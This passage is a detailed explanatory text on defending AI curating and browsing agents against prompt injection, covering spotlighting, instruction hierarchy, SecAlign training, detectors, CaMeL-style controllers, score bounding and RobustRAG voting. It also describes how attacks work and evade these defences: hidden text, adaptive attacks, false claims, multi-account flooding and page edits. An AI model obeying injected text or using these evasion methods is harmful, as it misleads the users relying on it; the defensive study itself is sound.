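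Penalties also require knowing whom to punish. Nestaas and colleagues placed an attack on one page to promote a supposedly independent news site. The attack worked on Bing at most a quarter of the time, but in 80% of the successes Bing's answer never mentioned the page containing it. Punishing that page would not hurt the news site. If the search engine punished the news site instead, a rival could get the site removed by planting clumsy attacks that promote it.

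The woman's agent is in a weaker position than Google. It can refuse to show her the building company's articles again, but losing one reader won't deter the company. For a penalty to matter, many agents would have to share their findings, or a platform that the company depends on would have to act on them. A rule against hidden text or embedded commands also doesn't cover the company's list of best places to live, so strict enforcement might lead the company to write more of these lists.

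None of this would do much to stop the largest group of injections, which mostly come from people who want AI systems to leave their material alone. Site owners already have robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, but Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents don't consistently follow it. They suggest that owners need a machine-readable, enforceable way to state their wishes. Owners who could rely on that would have less reason to plant prompts, such as those asking a model for random numbers.

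## Defences that mark, train or detect

Penalties deter only producers whom a search engine can identify and who have something to lose, so a developer building the woman's digest has to assume that some hostile text will reach it. Developers usually try to keep the model from acting on that text without limiting what the agent can do. They label the text as untrusted, train the model to give it no authority, or run separate software to catch it first.

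### Marking untrusted text

The simplest label is a pair of delimiters. Software puts one before each post and one after it, and the developer uses the system prompt to tell the model to judge the text between them without following any instructions it contains. An author who knows the delimiters can copy them into a post, so developers choose random ones or delete copies from incoming text.

Microsoft researchers extended the idea in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), which describes three forms of *spotlighting*. *Delimiting* is the method above. *Marking* spreads a signal through the whole text, for instance by replacing every space, so that no stretch of it looks like ordinary input. *Encoding* rewrites the text in a cipher-like form that the model can decode but that doesn't read as prose. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over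 50% to under 2% on GPT models that are now obsolete. With encoding, a model that decodes badly will also rank honest posts badly.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's test of a version of marking on Gemini. Software inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body, and the system instructions included a matching warning. The model became less likely to follow injected text, and its summaries stayed mostly as good as before.

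When the researchers varied the settings, they found that spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, so that the model received only fragments of a phrase it would otherwise have treated as a command. The method was designed to work by making the text's origin obvious to the model. They expected it to protect less well in some other languages. The finding fits what Ye and colleagues saw inside open models, where the style of a passage outweighed its label. If the model responds to style, disrupting the style will protect it better than adding a label.

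Every post in a feed comes from a stranger, so an "untrusted" label would apply to all 300 candidates and couldn't help the model tell the building company's article from the council's notice. Labels about how the posts were selected may not help either. In Usman's study, a warning that an untrusted system might have over-represented one side made almost no difference.

### Training a model to rank its sources

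The *instruction hierarchy*, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that arrives through a tool. In training, the model sees conversations in which instructions from a lower-ranked source conflict with those from a higher-ranked one, and it is rewarded for following the higher-ranked source. The defence adds no extra step when the model is in use. If the user asks for nothing sponsored and a company's article contains an instruction to give it a high score, the trained model should follow the user's request.

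The hierarchy depends on text arriving at the right level, so it doesn't protect against the "Summarize with AI" links or planted memories, which can reach the model with the user's authority.

StruQ and SecAlign, two academic defences, train a model to respect a single boundary between instructions and data. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), both mark that boundary with reserved delimiters and filter any copies out of incoming data so that an outsider can't forge them. Both then fine-tune the model. StruQ uses examples with commands planted in the data, where the right answer ignores the command. SecAlign also shows the model the wrong answer and trains it to prefer the right one.

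*SecAlign* (2024) uses a program to build its training examples from an existing collection of tasks and answers. The program takes one task and adds an unrelated instruction to its data. In one example, the task is to write a Python function, and the data contains a description of the function, which should check whether a number is prime, and then a question about dinosaurs. The preferred reply is the function, and the rejected reply answers the question. Nobody has to judge which reply is better, because the program adds the unrelated instruction itself. About 90% of the added instructions are plain, and the rest are disguised.

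Call the whole input x, the preferred reply y⁺ and the rejected reply y⁻. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀(y | x) the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. SecAlign uses *direct preference optimisation*, a standard method that adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

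Here E averages over the training examples, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change in the probabilities counts. The training should make the answer to the real task more likely than it was before, and the answer to the planted instruction less likely.

At the start, the model and the frozen copy agree, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Suppose that after some training the function has become twice as likely and the dinosaur answer a hundred times less likely. With β = 0.1,

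0.1 × (log 2 + log 100) = 0.1 × (0.693 + 4.605) = 0.530

and the loss falls to −log σ(0.530) = 0.463. If the dinosaur answer becomes ten thousand times less likely instead, the loss falls to 0.316. The model therefore keeps gaining from pushing the obedient answer further down, even when that answer is already rare. StruQ's training gives it no such direct incentive.

*May I have your Attention?* reports that both defences brought the success rate of hand-written attacks close to 0%, and that SecAlign did almost as well against GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's internals to search for text that works.

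This kind of training can make models less useful, as it did when Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models. Instructions in a web page can have a legitimate use. If the woman asks her agent to object to a planning application by following the instructions on the council's page, a model that has learned to ignore every instruction in data can't help her.

### Detectors, and what a flag is worth

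A detector reads each item before the main model acts on it and scores how likely the item is to contain an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software deletes the item, hides it or attaches a warning. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detector called Prompt Shields. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results for text resembling an injected instruction, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. A developer can replace a detector without retraining the main model, which is an advantage when attacks change.

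Detection is harder than the accuracy figures suggest when attacks are rare. If a million posts include 100 injected ones, a detector that catches 99% of the injected posts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 99 injected posts and 9,999 honest ones.

| | Injected posts | Honest posts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 1 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 10,098 flags, of which 99 are right, or about one in a hundred. In general, if a share p of posts carries an injection, the detector catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

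share of flags that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on p, the share of items that carry an injection. If p were 1%, about the share of résumés that Zhang and colleagues flagged for hidden text, half of the flags would be correct. If p were about eight in a million, the rate Khodayari and colleagues found for pages on the open web, one flag in 1,250 would be correct.

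The woman's digest has 300 candidate posts a day. If one post in 10,000 is injected, she would meet an injected post about once in 33 days, while the detector would wrongly flag about three honest posts every day. If the software deletes whatever the detector flags, she loses roughly 100 honest posts for each hostile one it stops, and she never sees which ones. For half of the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one honest post in 10,000.

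Running a second check on flagged posts takes fewer resources. If a different detector had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would confirm 98 of the 99 injected posts and only 100 of the 9,999 honest ones, so about half of the final flags would be right. Real detectors probably tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging tutorials about prompt injection, so a reader who follows AI security would lose far more of her feed than one who follows buses.

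Some detectors, such as Dong and colleagues' probes, read the model's internal state instead of the text. The automated attacker in that study was designed to get past the model, so the study doesn't show how well the probes would work against an attacker designed to evade both. The false alarm arithmetic also applies to probes.

### Removing text that a person could not see

Hidden text is easier to handle than hostile wording because software can look for it without understanding what it means. The software compares the words in a page's code with what a browser would display and removes any that a visitor couldn't read, so the model receives roughly what a person would see. For a PDF, it can compare the text layer with the drawn page.

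Stripping hidden text could have stopped most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, since visitors couldn't see them. It would also have removed the false invoice amount from Gibney's email and the sixth problem from Howard's quiz, if the software recognised how each was hidden. Stripping also works on hidden text that contains no command, such as the lists of skills in the résumés, which a detector trained on commands would probably miss.

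Stripping hidden text can also remove image descriptions, which are useful to a model that can't process images. Flagging every document that contains hidden text would catch innocent ones, as it did with the résumés. Crude extraction can make things worse, because it keeps the hidden text but discards the evidence that it was hidden.

Stripping hidden text probably helps much less on a social feed, because a post usually appears as typed and the producer has fewer ways to show the reader one text and the model another. The producer can also write the injection in plain view.

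### Scores on fixed tests and scores against adaptive attacks

Most of the low figures above come from attacks that predate the defence. An attacker can study a new defence and try something else. An *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the defence, is therefore a better test of how well the defence will work.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, provides the strongest evidence on how well these defences work. The researchers tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks tuned to each one. The twelve included marking (spotlighting), training (StruQ and Meta's successor to SecAlign) and several detectors. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers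 also held a contest in which more than 500 human participants defeated every defence they faced.

*May I have your Attention?* reached a similar result for StruQ and SecAlign alone, breaking both with attacks that took account of the models' architecture. SecAlign had previously resisted nearly all automated attacks tried against it, but its near-zero score came from a strong attack designed for language models in general, which was evidently a poor substitute for one fitted to the defence.

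How much this matters for a curating agent depends on what a content producer can learn. The researchers could query their targets repeatedly, and in some tests they had access to the models' internals. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the system they face, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to steal files from a particular company, but less reassuring for a consumer product that ranks posts or shops. The building company can open its own account on the same service, ask for a digest of planning news, and watch where its article lands after each revision, all without appearing to attack anyone. In SIREN, a business reached first place within 20 attempts in half of the trials.

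The 90% figures are best read as the success rate a patient attacker can reach, not as an estimate of how often an ordinary injection succeeds. A defence that stops stock phrases still has some value because most of the injections found in the web surveys use them, but developers can't rely on it to keep working once sellers have money at stake.

### What the laboratories report for current models

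Model developers now report prompt-injection results in *system cards*, the safety reports published with their models. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic gives figures from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public hijacking contests. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models and used them in 37 scenarios. The table shows how often, in per cent, at least one attack worked within the attempts allowed.

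| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to injection but with filters for dangerous requests, which sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. This hardly affected the result, because the two models failed about equally often. Most of the successful attacks came in tasks where the agent operates a computer through its screen (4.1% at 15 attempts). When the agent used tools, which is closer to how a digest would fetch posts, the rate was 0.0%.

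These attacks did not adapt to Fable 5.1, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security". For example, Opus 5 scored 2.0% at 15 attempts when it came out in July, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported. The same model scored 4.8% in September, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reports. Other testing conditions also changed, but newer attacks are the most likely reason that the rate more than doubled.

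The same article reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, although a model that failed in 2.3% of such scenarios would still pass all 129 about one time in twenty. The card for Fable 5.1 describes browser attacks that testers developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, then reused on newer ones. In its coding and computer-use tests, by contrast, attackers can refine their text against the model's responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

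OpenAI tests direct and indirect injection separately, and the indirect rate is the relevant one for a curating agent. In August 2026, about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks by playing against other models. The two smaller versions, Terra and Luna, had indirect rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. In October, 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

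These rates are averages over attempts, so the closest match in Anthropic's figures is the one-attempt column. The two companies' figures still aren't comparable, because their attacks and tasks differ. Both companies released newer models in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, so the figures here are for the previous generation.

In February 2026, a single prompt-injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in screen-based computer use, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. No attempt succeeded against the same model in a coding environment, so one overall figure for a model can obscure large differences between settings.

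### A small rate, every day

An agent reads hostile text again and again, and a low rate per attempt adds up. Suppose five injected posts reach the woman's agent each day and each has a 1% chance of success:

5 × 0.01 × 365 = 18.25

The agent is misled about 18 times a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds in a given month is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%.

An attack success rate of 1% is realistic for a well-defended system. PYMNTS describes Anthropic's 1% rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. The agent would be misled about twice a year at Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% per attempt, and about 52 times a year at GPT-6 Sol's 2.9%. Those rates come from strong attacks, so casual injections should succeed less often.

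Repeated injection attempts are not really independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Presumably the attacks succeeded early against some targets and kept failing against others, however often the attacker tried.

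This changes who is affected but leaves the average at 18 a year, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked. If one article in a hundred fools the agent every time and the rest never do, some readers will get distorted digests repeatedly while others notice nothing all year. When thousands of people use the same agent, a single article that fools it can reach all of them on the same morning.

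The least certain assumption is five attempts a day. If attempts were as rare as the web survey implies for random pages, the agent would be misled less than once a century. A feed on a subject where sellers compete for one recommendation could easily have a higher rate of attempts than random pages, but nobody has measured how much higher.

### Why biased judgement mostly escapes both the tests and the defences

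Anthropic measures how often an attacker gets the model "to follow an injected instruction". The Gray Swan scenarios count irreversible harmful actions, including data theft, data destruction, system takeover and unintended payments. *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, gives agents realistic office work. One example task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy, but the benchmark scores attackers on outcomes such as stolen data and ransomware. Judging by those outcomes, an agent could recommend the attacker's preferred bonds and still pass.

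These tests would miss a puff piece at the top of the woman's digest unless the model had put it there by following a command, and even then they don't count that harm. Independent researchers have measured biased judgement, and the search agents that Chen and colleagues tested were misled by fake sources far more often than they followed commands. A very low rate in a system card is therefore little evidence of how well a model ranks things when sellers lie to it.

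The defences all miss false claims that contain no instructions, because of how each one works. Suppose the company's article falsely says that its block won the city's design prize. Spotlighting tells the model not to follow instructions in the article, but there are none in it. The model still has to use the article's content to judge whether the woman would want to read it. Telling the model to disregard the whole article would stop the lie from influencing the ranking, but the model could then no longer rank the article.

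SecAlign's training needs two replies to each input, one that does the user's task and one that does the attacker's. An article that falsely claims a prize adds no second task, so the accurate score and the inflated score both answer the developer's question. The program that builds the training set can't label either one as preferred without data on whether the building won the prize. Planted instructions are easy to label because the program planted them. Someone could plant false claims too, but a model can't learn which real prizes exist from a few thousand invented ones. At best it might learn to distrust unsupported claims, which would also count against an architect who really did win.

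A detector that looks for commands won't flag an article in which a company falsely claims to have won a prize, because the article contains no commands. To detect the false claim, a system would have to check it against a source that the company didn't write, and do the same for every other claim that affects the ranking. Stripping hidden text would remove the claim only if the company had hidden it, which it has no reason to do.

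Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI now compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which a con artist deceives an employee. This comparison suits false claims better than the older one with SQL injection. Con artists sometimes give orders, but more often they supply a false reason and let the employee reach the wrong decision. An employee who refuses every order from a stranger can therefore still be deceived by a forged invoice.

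## Defences in the design of the system

David C advises designers of AI agents to limit what the model can do once a prompt injection has succeeded. Similarly, a company can't make its clerks immune to forged invoices, but it can require a second signature on large payments so that one deceived clerk can't lose much.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a strict rule. Once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. Ordinary code has to enforce the rule, because hostile text could stop a model from enforcing it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such code to a *reference monitor*, a component that security engineers have built since the 1970s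 to check every request against fixed rules before it is carried out.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, the *controller*, passes material between them and stores it in named variables.

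Suppose the woman asks for a summary of the latest post about the bus lane.

1. The controller gives her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest post and names the variable, VAR1, that will hold it.
3. The controller fetches the post. The privileged model learns only that VAR1 is ready.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
5. The controller puts the actual text into a request to the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2.
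6. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the summary appears on her screen.

If the post contains an instruction to message all her contacts, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model can't send messages. Its summary could contain another injection, so the privileged model refers to the summary by a variable name and never reads it. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

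Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would defeat it. It also treats everything the user submits as trusted, so it wouldn't stop the prefilled "Summarize with AI" prompts.

### CaMeL and its successors

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a further flaw that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues found in his design. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. Hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant takes only the actions the user asked for but sends the document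 to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, to close this gap. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches a label, called a *capability*, to each value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A value computed from another inherits its label, and the interpreter checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. Bob's address came from notes that someone else could have edited, so a policy of sending email only to trusted recipients would block the message or make the assistant ask first.

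The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel while attackers plant instructions in the data. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The quarantined model has an easier job than the planner, so it can be smaller, which may offset some of the extra computation. Willison adds that the quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

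Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models and found a much larger drop in completed tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but finished only 18 of 48 runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the checks off. The rules were so strict that they made many tasks impossible. Someone also has to write and maintain these rules, and a user who must approve every exception may soon approve them all without looking.

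Later designs try to lower that price or extend the protection:

- FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also tracks labels, but it lets the planner work one step at a time. With suitable policies it stopped every injection in AgentDojo.
- Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plan can explicitly approve an untrusted value for a particular use. It finished about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.
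- Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, extended CaMeL to groups of agents. One CaMeL agent can put untrusted text into a request to another, which then treats that text as an instruction from its user. With a separate channel for untrusted data, attack success fell to 0.0%, compared with 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL alone and 12.9% without CaMeL.

A curating agent that passes its digest to a second agent to email would have the weakness Peters-Gill and colleagues found, unless it passed the digest as data rather than as instructions.

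Browsing is harder to protect, because an agent normally decides what to click after seeing the page. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every contingency in advance. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and the system retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A page could still influence which prepared branch the agent followed. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to click through to the attacker's site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes giving each branch its own list of permitted destinations and tools.

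Most of these figures come from fixed attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that such tests overstated how well earlier defences worked. They tried a hand-written adaptive attack on Progent, which applies rules to each tool call. Progent had already cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the test used one attack template on one small model.

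### Six patterns, applied to a digest

A general-purpose assistant is hard to secure because it might need any tool at any time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend building agents for narrower jobs and describe six patterns for doing so. The last column of the table applies each pattern to the woman's digest.

| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile article could still do |
|---|---|---|
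| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, which can't read articles either |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading anything | Distort scores and summaries |
| Map-reduce | Separate model calls each process one item, and a later step combines their restricted answers | Distort its own score |
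| Dual model | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Distort what the quarantined model writes |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Distort scores and summaries |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt once the model has acted on it | Much the same as before, since this mainly guards against hostile prompts |

The paper analyses ten applications without running experiments. One is a product recommender that summarises customer reviews. Its safest version uses map-reduce, in which a separate model call processes each review and can return only fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". An injection could make the model return every category for that review, but a well-written fake review could do the same. The injection can't change how the model processes other reviews or other products.

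### The limit for a curator

A CaMeL-style plan for the digest might look like this:

```
posts = get_candidates()
for post in posts:
    post.score = quarantined_model("Rate fit from 0 to 10", post)
show(top_ten(posts))
```

If the building company's article makes the quarantined model return 10 instead of 2, the program still runs as planned. It calls no unexpected tool and sends nothing to a stranger, and the woman receives the ten posts with the highest scores. The interpreter records that each score depends on untrusted text, but that is true of every post in the digest, so a policy against showing her anything derived from strangers' writing would block them all.

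Debenedetti and two of his CaMeL co-authors also worked on the design-patterns paper, which acknowledges this limit. In its example, an assistant emails a user's schedule to his boss. CaMeL's pattern can fix the recipient in advance, but an injection in the calendar can still alter the text of the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) makes the same point about summaries, since CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final output.

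Narisetty and colleagues separate content failures, in which a system says something harmful, from authorisation failures, in which it does something harmful. The defences they review address authorisation failures. A digest with the wrong article at the top is a content failure, even if the system was authorised to take every action that produced it.

The few attacks that got past these systems fit this description. Both failures in Garby and colleagues' tests came from a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. In CaMeL's own evaluation, one of the two successful injections involved an agent that quoted hotel reviews word for word. Garby and colleagues attribute this one to the way the benchmark detects success, which is fair for a test of actions, but someone choosing a hotel would still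 have received the attacker's text.

### Bounding the damage to a score

A designer who can't guarantee a correct judgement can still limit how much one item affects the result. Most of the protection comes from pointwise scoring, where a separate model call scores each item, which keeps the company's text from affecting the score of the council's notice.

The surrounding code can also reject any answer except a whole number from 0 to 10, so an accepted answer cannot contain a sentence addressed to another model, a link or a piece of the woman's profile. However, she loses the model's reasons for the score, and if she wants summaries, a separate call has to write each one.

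Fixed arithmetic can then combine the model's score with signals the article's wording can't change, such as the woman's past interest in the source. If L is the model's score, S is the score from the other signals and w is the weight on the model, the total is

T = wL + (1 − w)S

With w = 0.5, forcing the model's score from 2 to 10 adds 0.5 × 8 = 4 points. In this example, the woman's candidates also include a notice about a road closure.

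| Article | Model's score | Other signals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus consultation | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Planning decision | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Road closure | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Puff piece, honest score | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Puff piece, forced score | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |

The puff piece rises from fourth to third. The other three articles keep their totals and their relative order. If the model's score had been the only signal, the puff piece would have come first.

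In a listwise ranking of the same four articles, an attacker who controlled the model through the injection could choose any of the 24 possible orders. With separate scores, the attacker can only move the puff piece to one of four places, and the order of the other three articles stays fixed. With 20 articles, the attacker could choose from about 2.4 quintillion orders in a listwise ranking, but only 20 with separate scores.

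The bound doesn't make the attack harmless. If the digest has room for three articles, the road closure has dropped out of it. More generally, an article whose other signals come to S can reach at most

10w + (1 − w)S

which is 6.5 for the puff piece. Honest articles above that ceiling are safe from it, and those below may lose their place.

A smaller w lowers the ceiling but also reduces the benefit of having a model read the posts, because good posts from unknown accounts depend on the model's score just as hostile ones do. Suppose an unknown resident writes an excellent post about the bus lane, which scores 10 from the model and 2 from the other signals. With w = 0.5, its total is 6. Lowering w to 0.2 limits the forced puff piece to 4.4 but also reduces the resident's post to 3.6.

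Separate calls also cost more. If the instructions take 500 tokens and each post takes 60, scoring 300 posts one at a time requires 168,000 input tokens, while scoring them in batches of 20 requires 25,500. Software that reuses the computation for the repeated instructions could narrow the difference in cost. A model reading one post at a time also can't detect that five posts report the same story, so ordinary code has to look for duplicates.

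These bounds follow from the arithmetic alone, provided the code works as described. An experiment is needed to measure how much ranking quality a feed would lose by adopting them.

### How several items get around the bound

Suppose the digest has ten places and would normally contain the bus consultation, the planning decision and eight articles with totals of 6 or less. The company publishes eight puff pieces instead of one. If every injection works, all eight pieces score 6.5 and take the last eight places. The company then supplies 80% of the digest, even though no article has exceeded its limit.

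Limiting each author to one article forces the company to use eight accounts. MySky's final stage similarly stops repeated authors from taking over a feed. The protection then depends on how well the rules for creating accounts stop one company from opening many.

Giving new accounts little weight helps for a while. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, caps the influence of each new identity but acknowledges that enough fake ones can outweigh the legitimate members. If a new account had a weight of 0.05 and an established one a weight of 1, it would take 21 fakes to outweigh one established member. The proposal calls a waiting period a weak barrier against patient attackers.

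A stronger approach limits the group's total influence instead of each member's. *Web3Recommend* (2023), a recommender that relies on trust between users, aims to make fake identities almost useless beyond a certain number. In its experiments, one of a user's trusted contacts turns malicious and creates more and more fake identities. Research on such manipulation predates language models. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) derived limits on how far false ratings can distort recommendations, and suggested that some linear methods resist manipulation better than the commonly used nearest-neighbour ones.

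The weighted sum also protects less if its signals aren't independent. If one injection could raise both MySky's constructiveness signal and a language model's relevance score, for example, combining the two would provide little protection. Predicted engagement is safer at first, but an article that reaches the top by injection may then collect clicks from real readers, which raise its engagement score.

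### Asking each source separately

When several sources answer the same question, a system can query them one at a time and compare the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which applies this idea to *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a model answers from passages that a search has fetched.

RobustRAG normally puts each passage in a separate call, and the model says it doesn't know if the passage doesn't help. For multiple-choice questions, the most common answer wins. Let v₁ be the number of honest passages that support the leading answer, v₂ the number that support the runner-up, and k′ the number of hostile passages. The result can't change if

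v₁ − v₂ > k′

because each hostile passage can add only one vote. Suppose the woman asks whether the council has approved the bus lane. Among nine honest articles, six say yes, two say no and one doesn't say. The lead is four, so as many as three hostile articles can't change the answer, whatever they contain. A fourth could force a tie.

Free-text answers are hard to count as votes, so one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from them and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare keywords and has the model write a final answer from the rest, without the original passages. With ten usable answers, the default settings require a keyword to appear in at least two. A hostile passage that repeats a false name a hundred times still adds only one to that name's count, which is too low for the name to be kept.

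When one passage in ten was hostile, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of open ones. This guarantee holds whatever the hostile passage says, even if the attacker knows the whole system. The system might still answer the remaining questions correctly, but without a guarantee. In tests, actual attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time without the defence and at most 15% of the time with it. The models are obsolete, but the voting argument also applies to newer ones.

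RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG in the researchers' timings. Accuracy on short questions barely changed in most cases, but the quality of longer writing fell. When one model wrote biographies from keywords, another model's rating of them fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. The guarantee no longer held once half of the passages were hostile.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and biographies, so any benefit for recommenders is an inference. The method should suit a factual question that many sources cover, or a product with many independent reviews. It can't rank ten articles on ten different subjects, because their claims don't overlap. If only the building company mentions its design prize, the method has no other source to compare the claim with. When one company writes several of the sources, as in Chen and colleagues' tests of fake pages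 that agreed with one another, the method counts each as a separate vote.

### Judging the source

Records of who wrote an item could help a system judge claims that it can't check from the item's text alone. The system might give more weight to the council's own site than to a page that appeared last week, or tell the model where each claim came from.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, tested source labels on agents that search the web and write reports. Their attacker gave no instructions, but introduced an invented measure for comparing the options. Over 3,520 runs in an offline test environment, this made the attacker's choice the top pick in 16–28% of reports, while conventional prompt injection had almost no effect. Neither a detector nor anchoring the agent to the original question stopped the attack. Asking the agent to verify claims made its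 reports less useful. Labelling each source preserved their quality, but attackers could get past the labels by spreading the invented measure over several sites.

Scoring each article separately against the woman's written request should contain this attack better. If one article invents a "liveability index", that index won't be in the model's input when it scores the next. This follows from the design, and Luo and colleagues' results don't show how well it would work in practice.

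A curator that relies on reputation would need to track accounts as well as domains, because a site's good record is little evidence that a stranger's edit to it can be trusted. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier attack, WARP, that rewrote only about 13 words on a popular page open to public contributions. Research agents then cited the page in 38–51% of their reports. Even an accurate record makes it harder for newcomers to be heard, and an attacker can buy an old account.

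### Logs and "why am I seeing this?"

The system can log the text the model received, each part of the score and the final decision, including for rejected items. Such a log would have shown the hidden text in Gibney's email. The woman's software could also search the log for odd combinations, such as a model score of 10 for an article that scores poorly on every other signal. Some of those articles would be excellent posts from unknown people, so a match would be a reason to check an article but wouldn't prove that it contained an injection. Keeping the log also means storing a detailed record of what she reads.

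Explanation panels show users part of that record. According to AT Protocol, MySky's panel, headed "Why Am I Seeing This?", shows where a post came from and how each ranking and diversity component affected its position. For the puff piece, a similar panel could show that the company's own site published it and that nearly all its points came from the language model, which would give a woman who had asked not to see sponsored content good reason to be suspicious.

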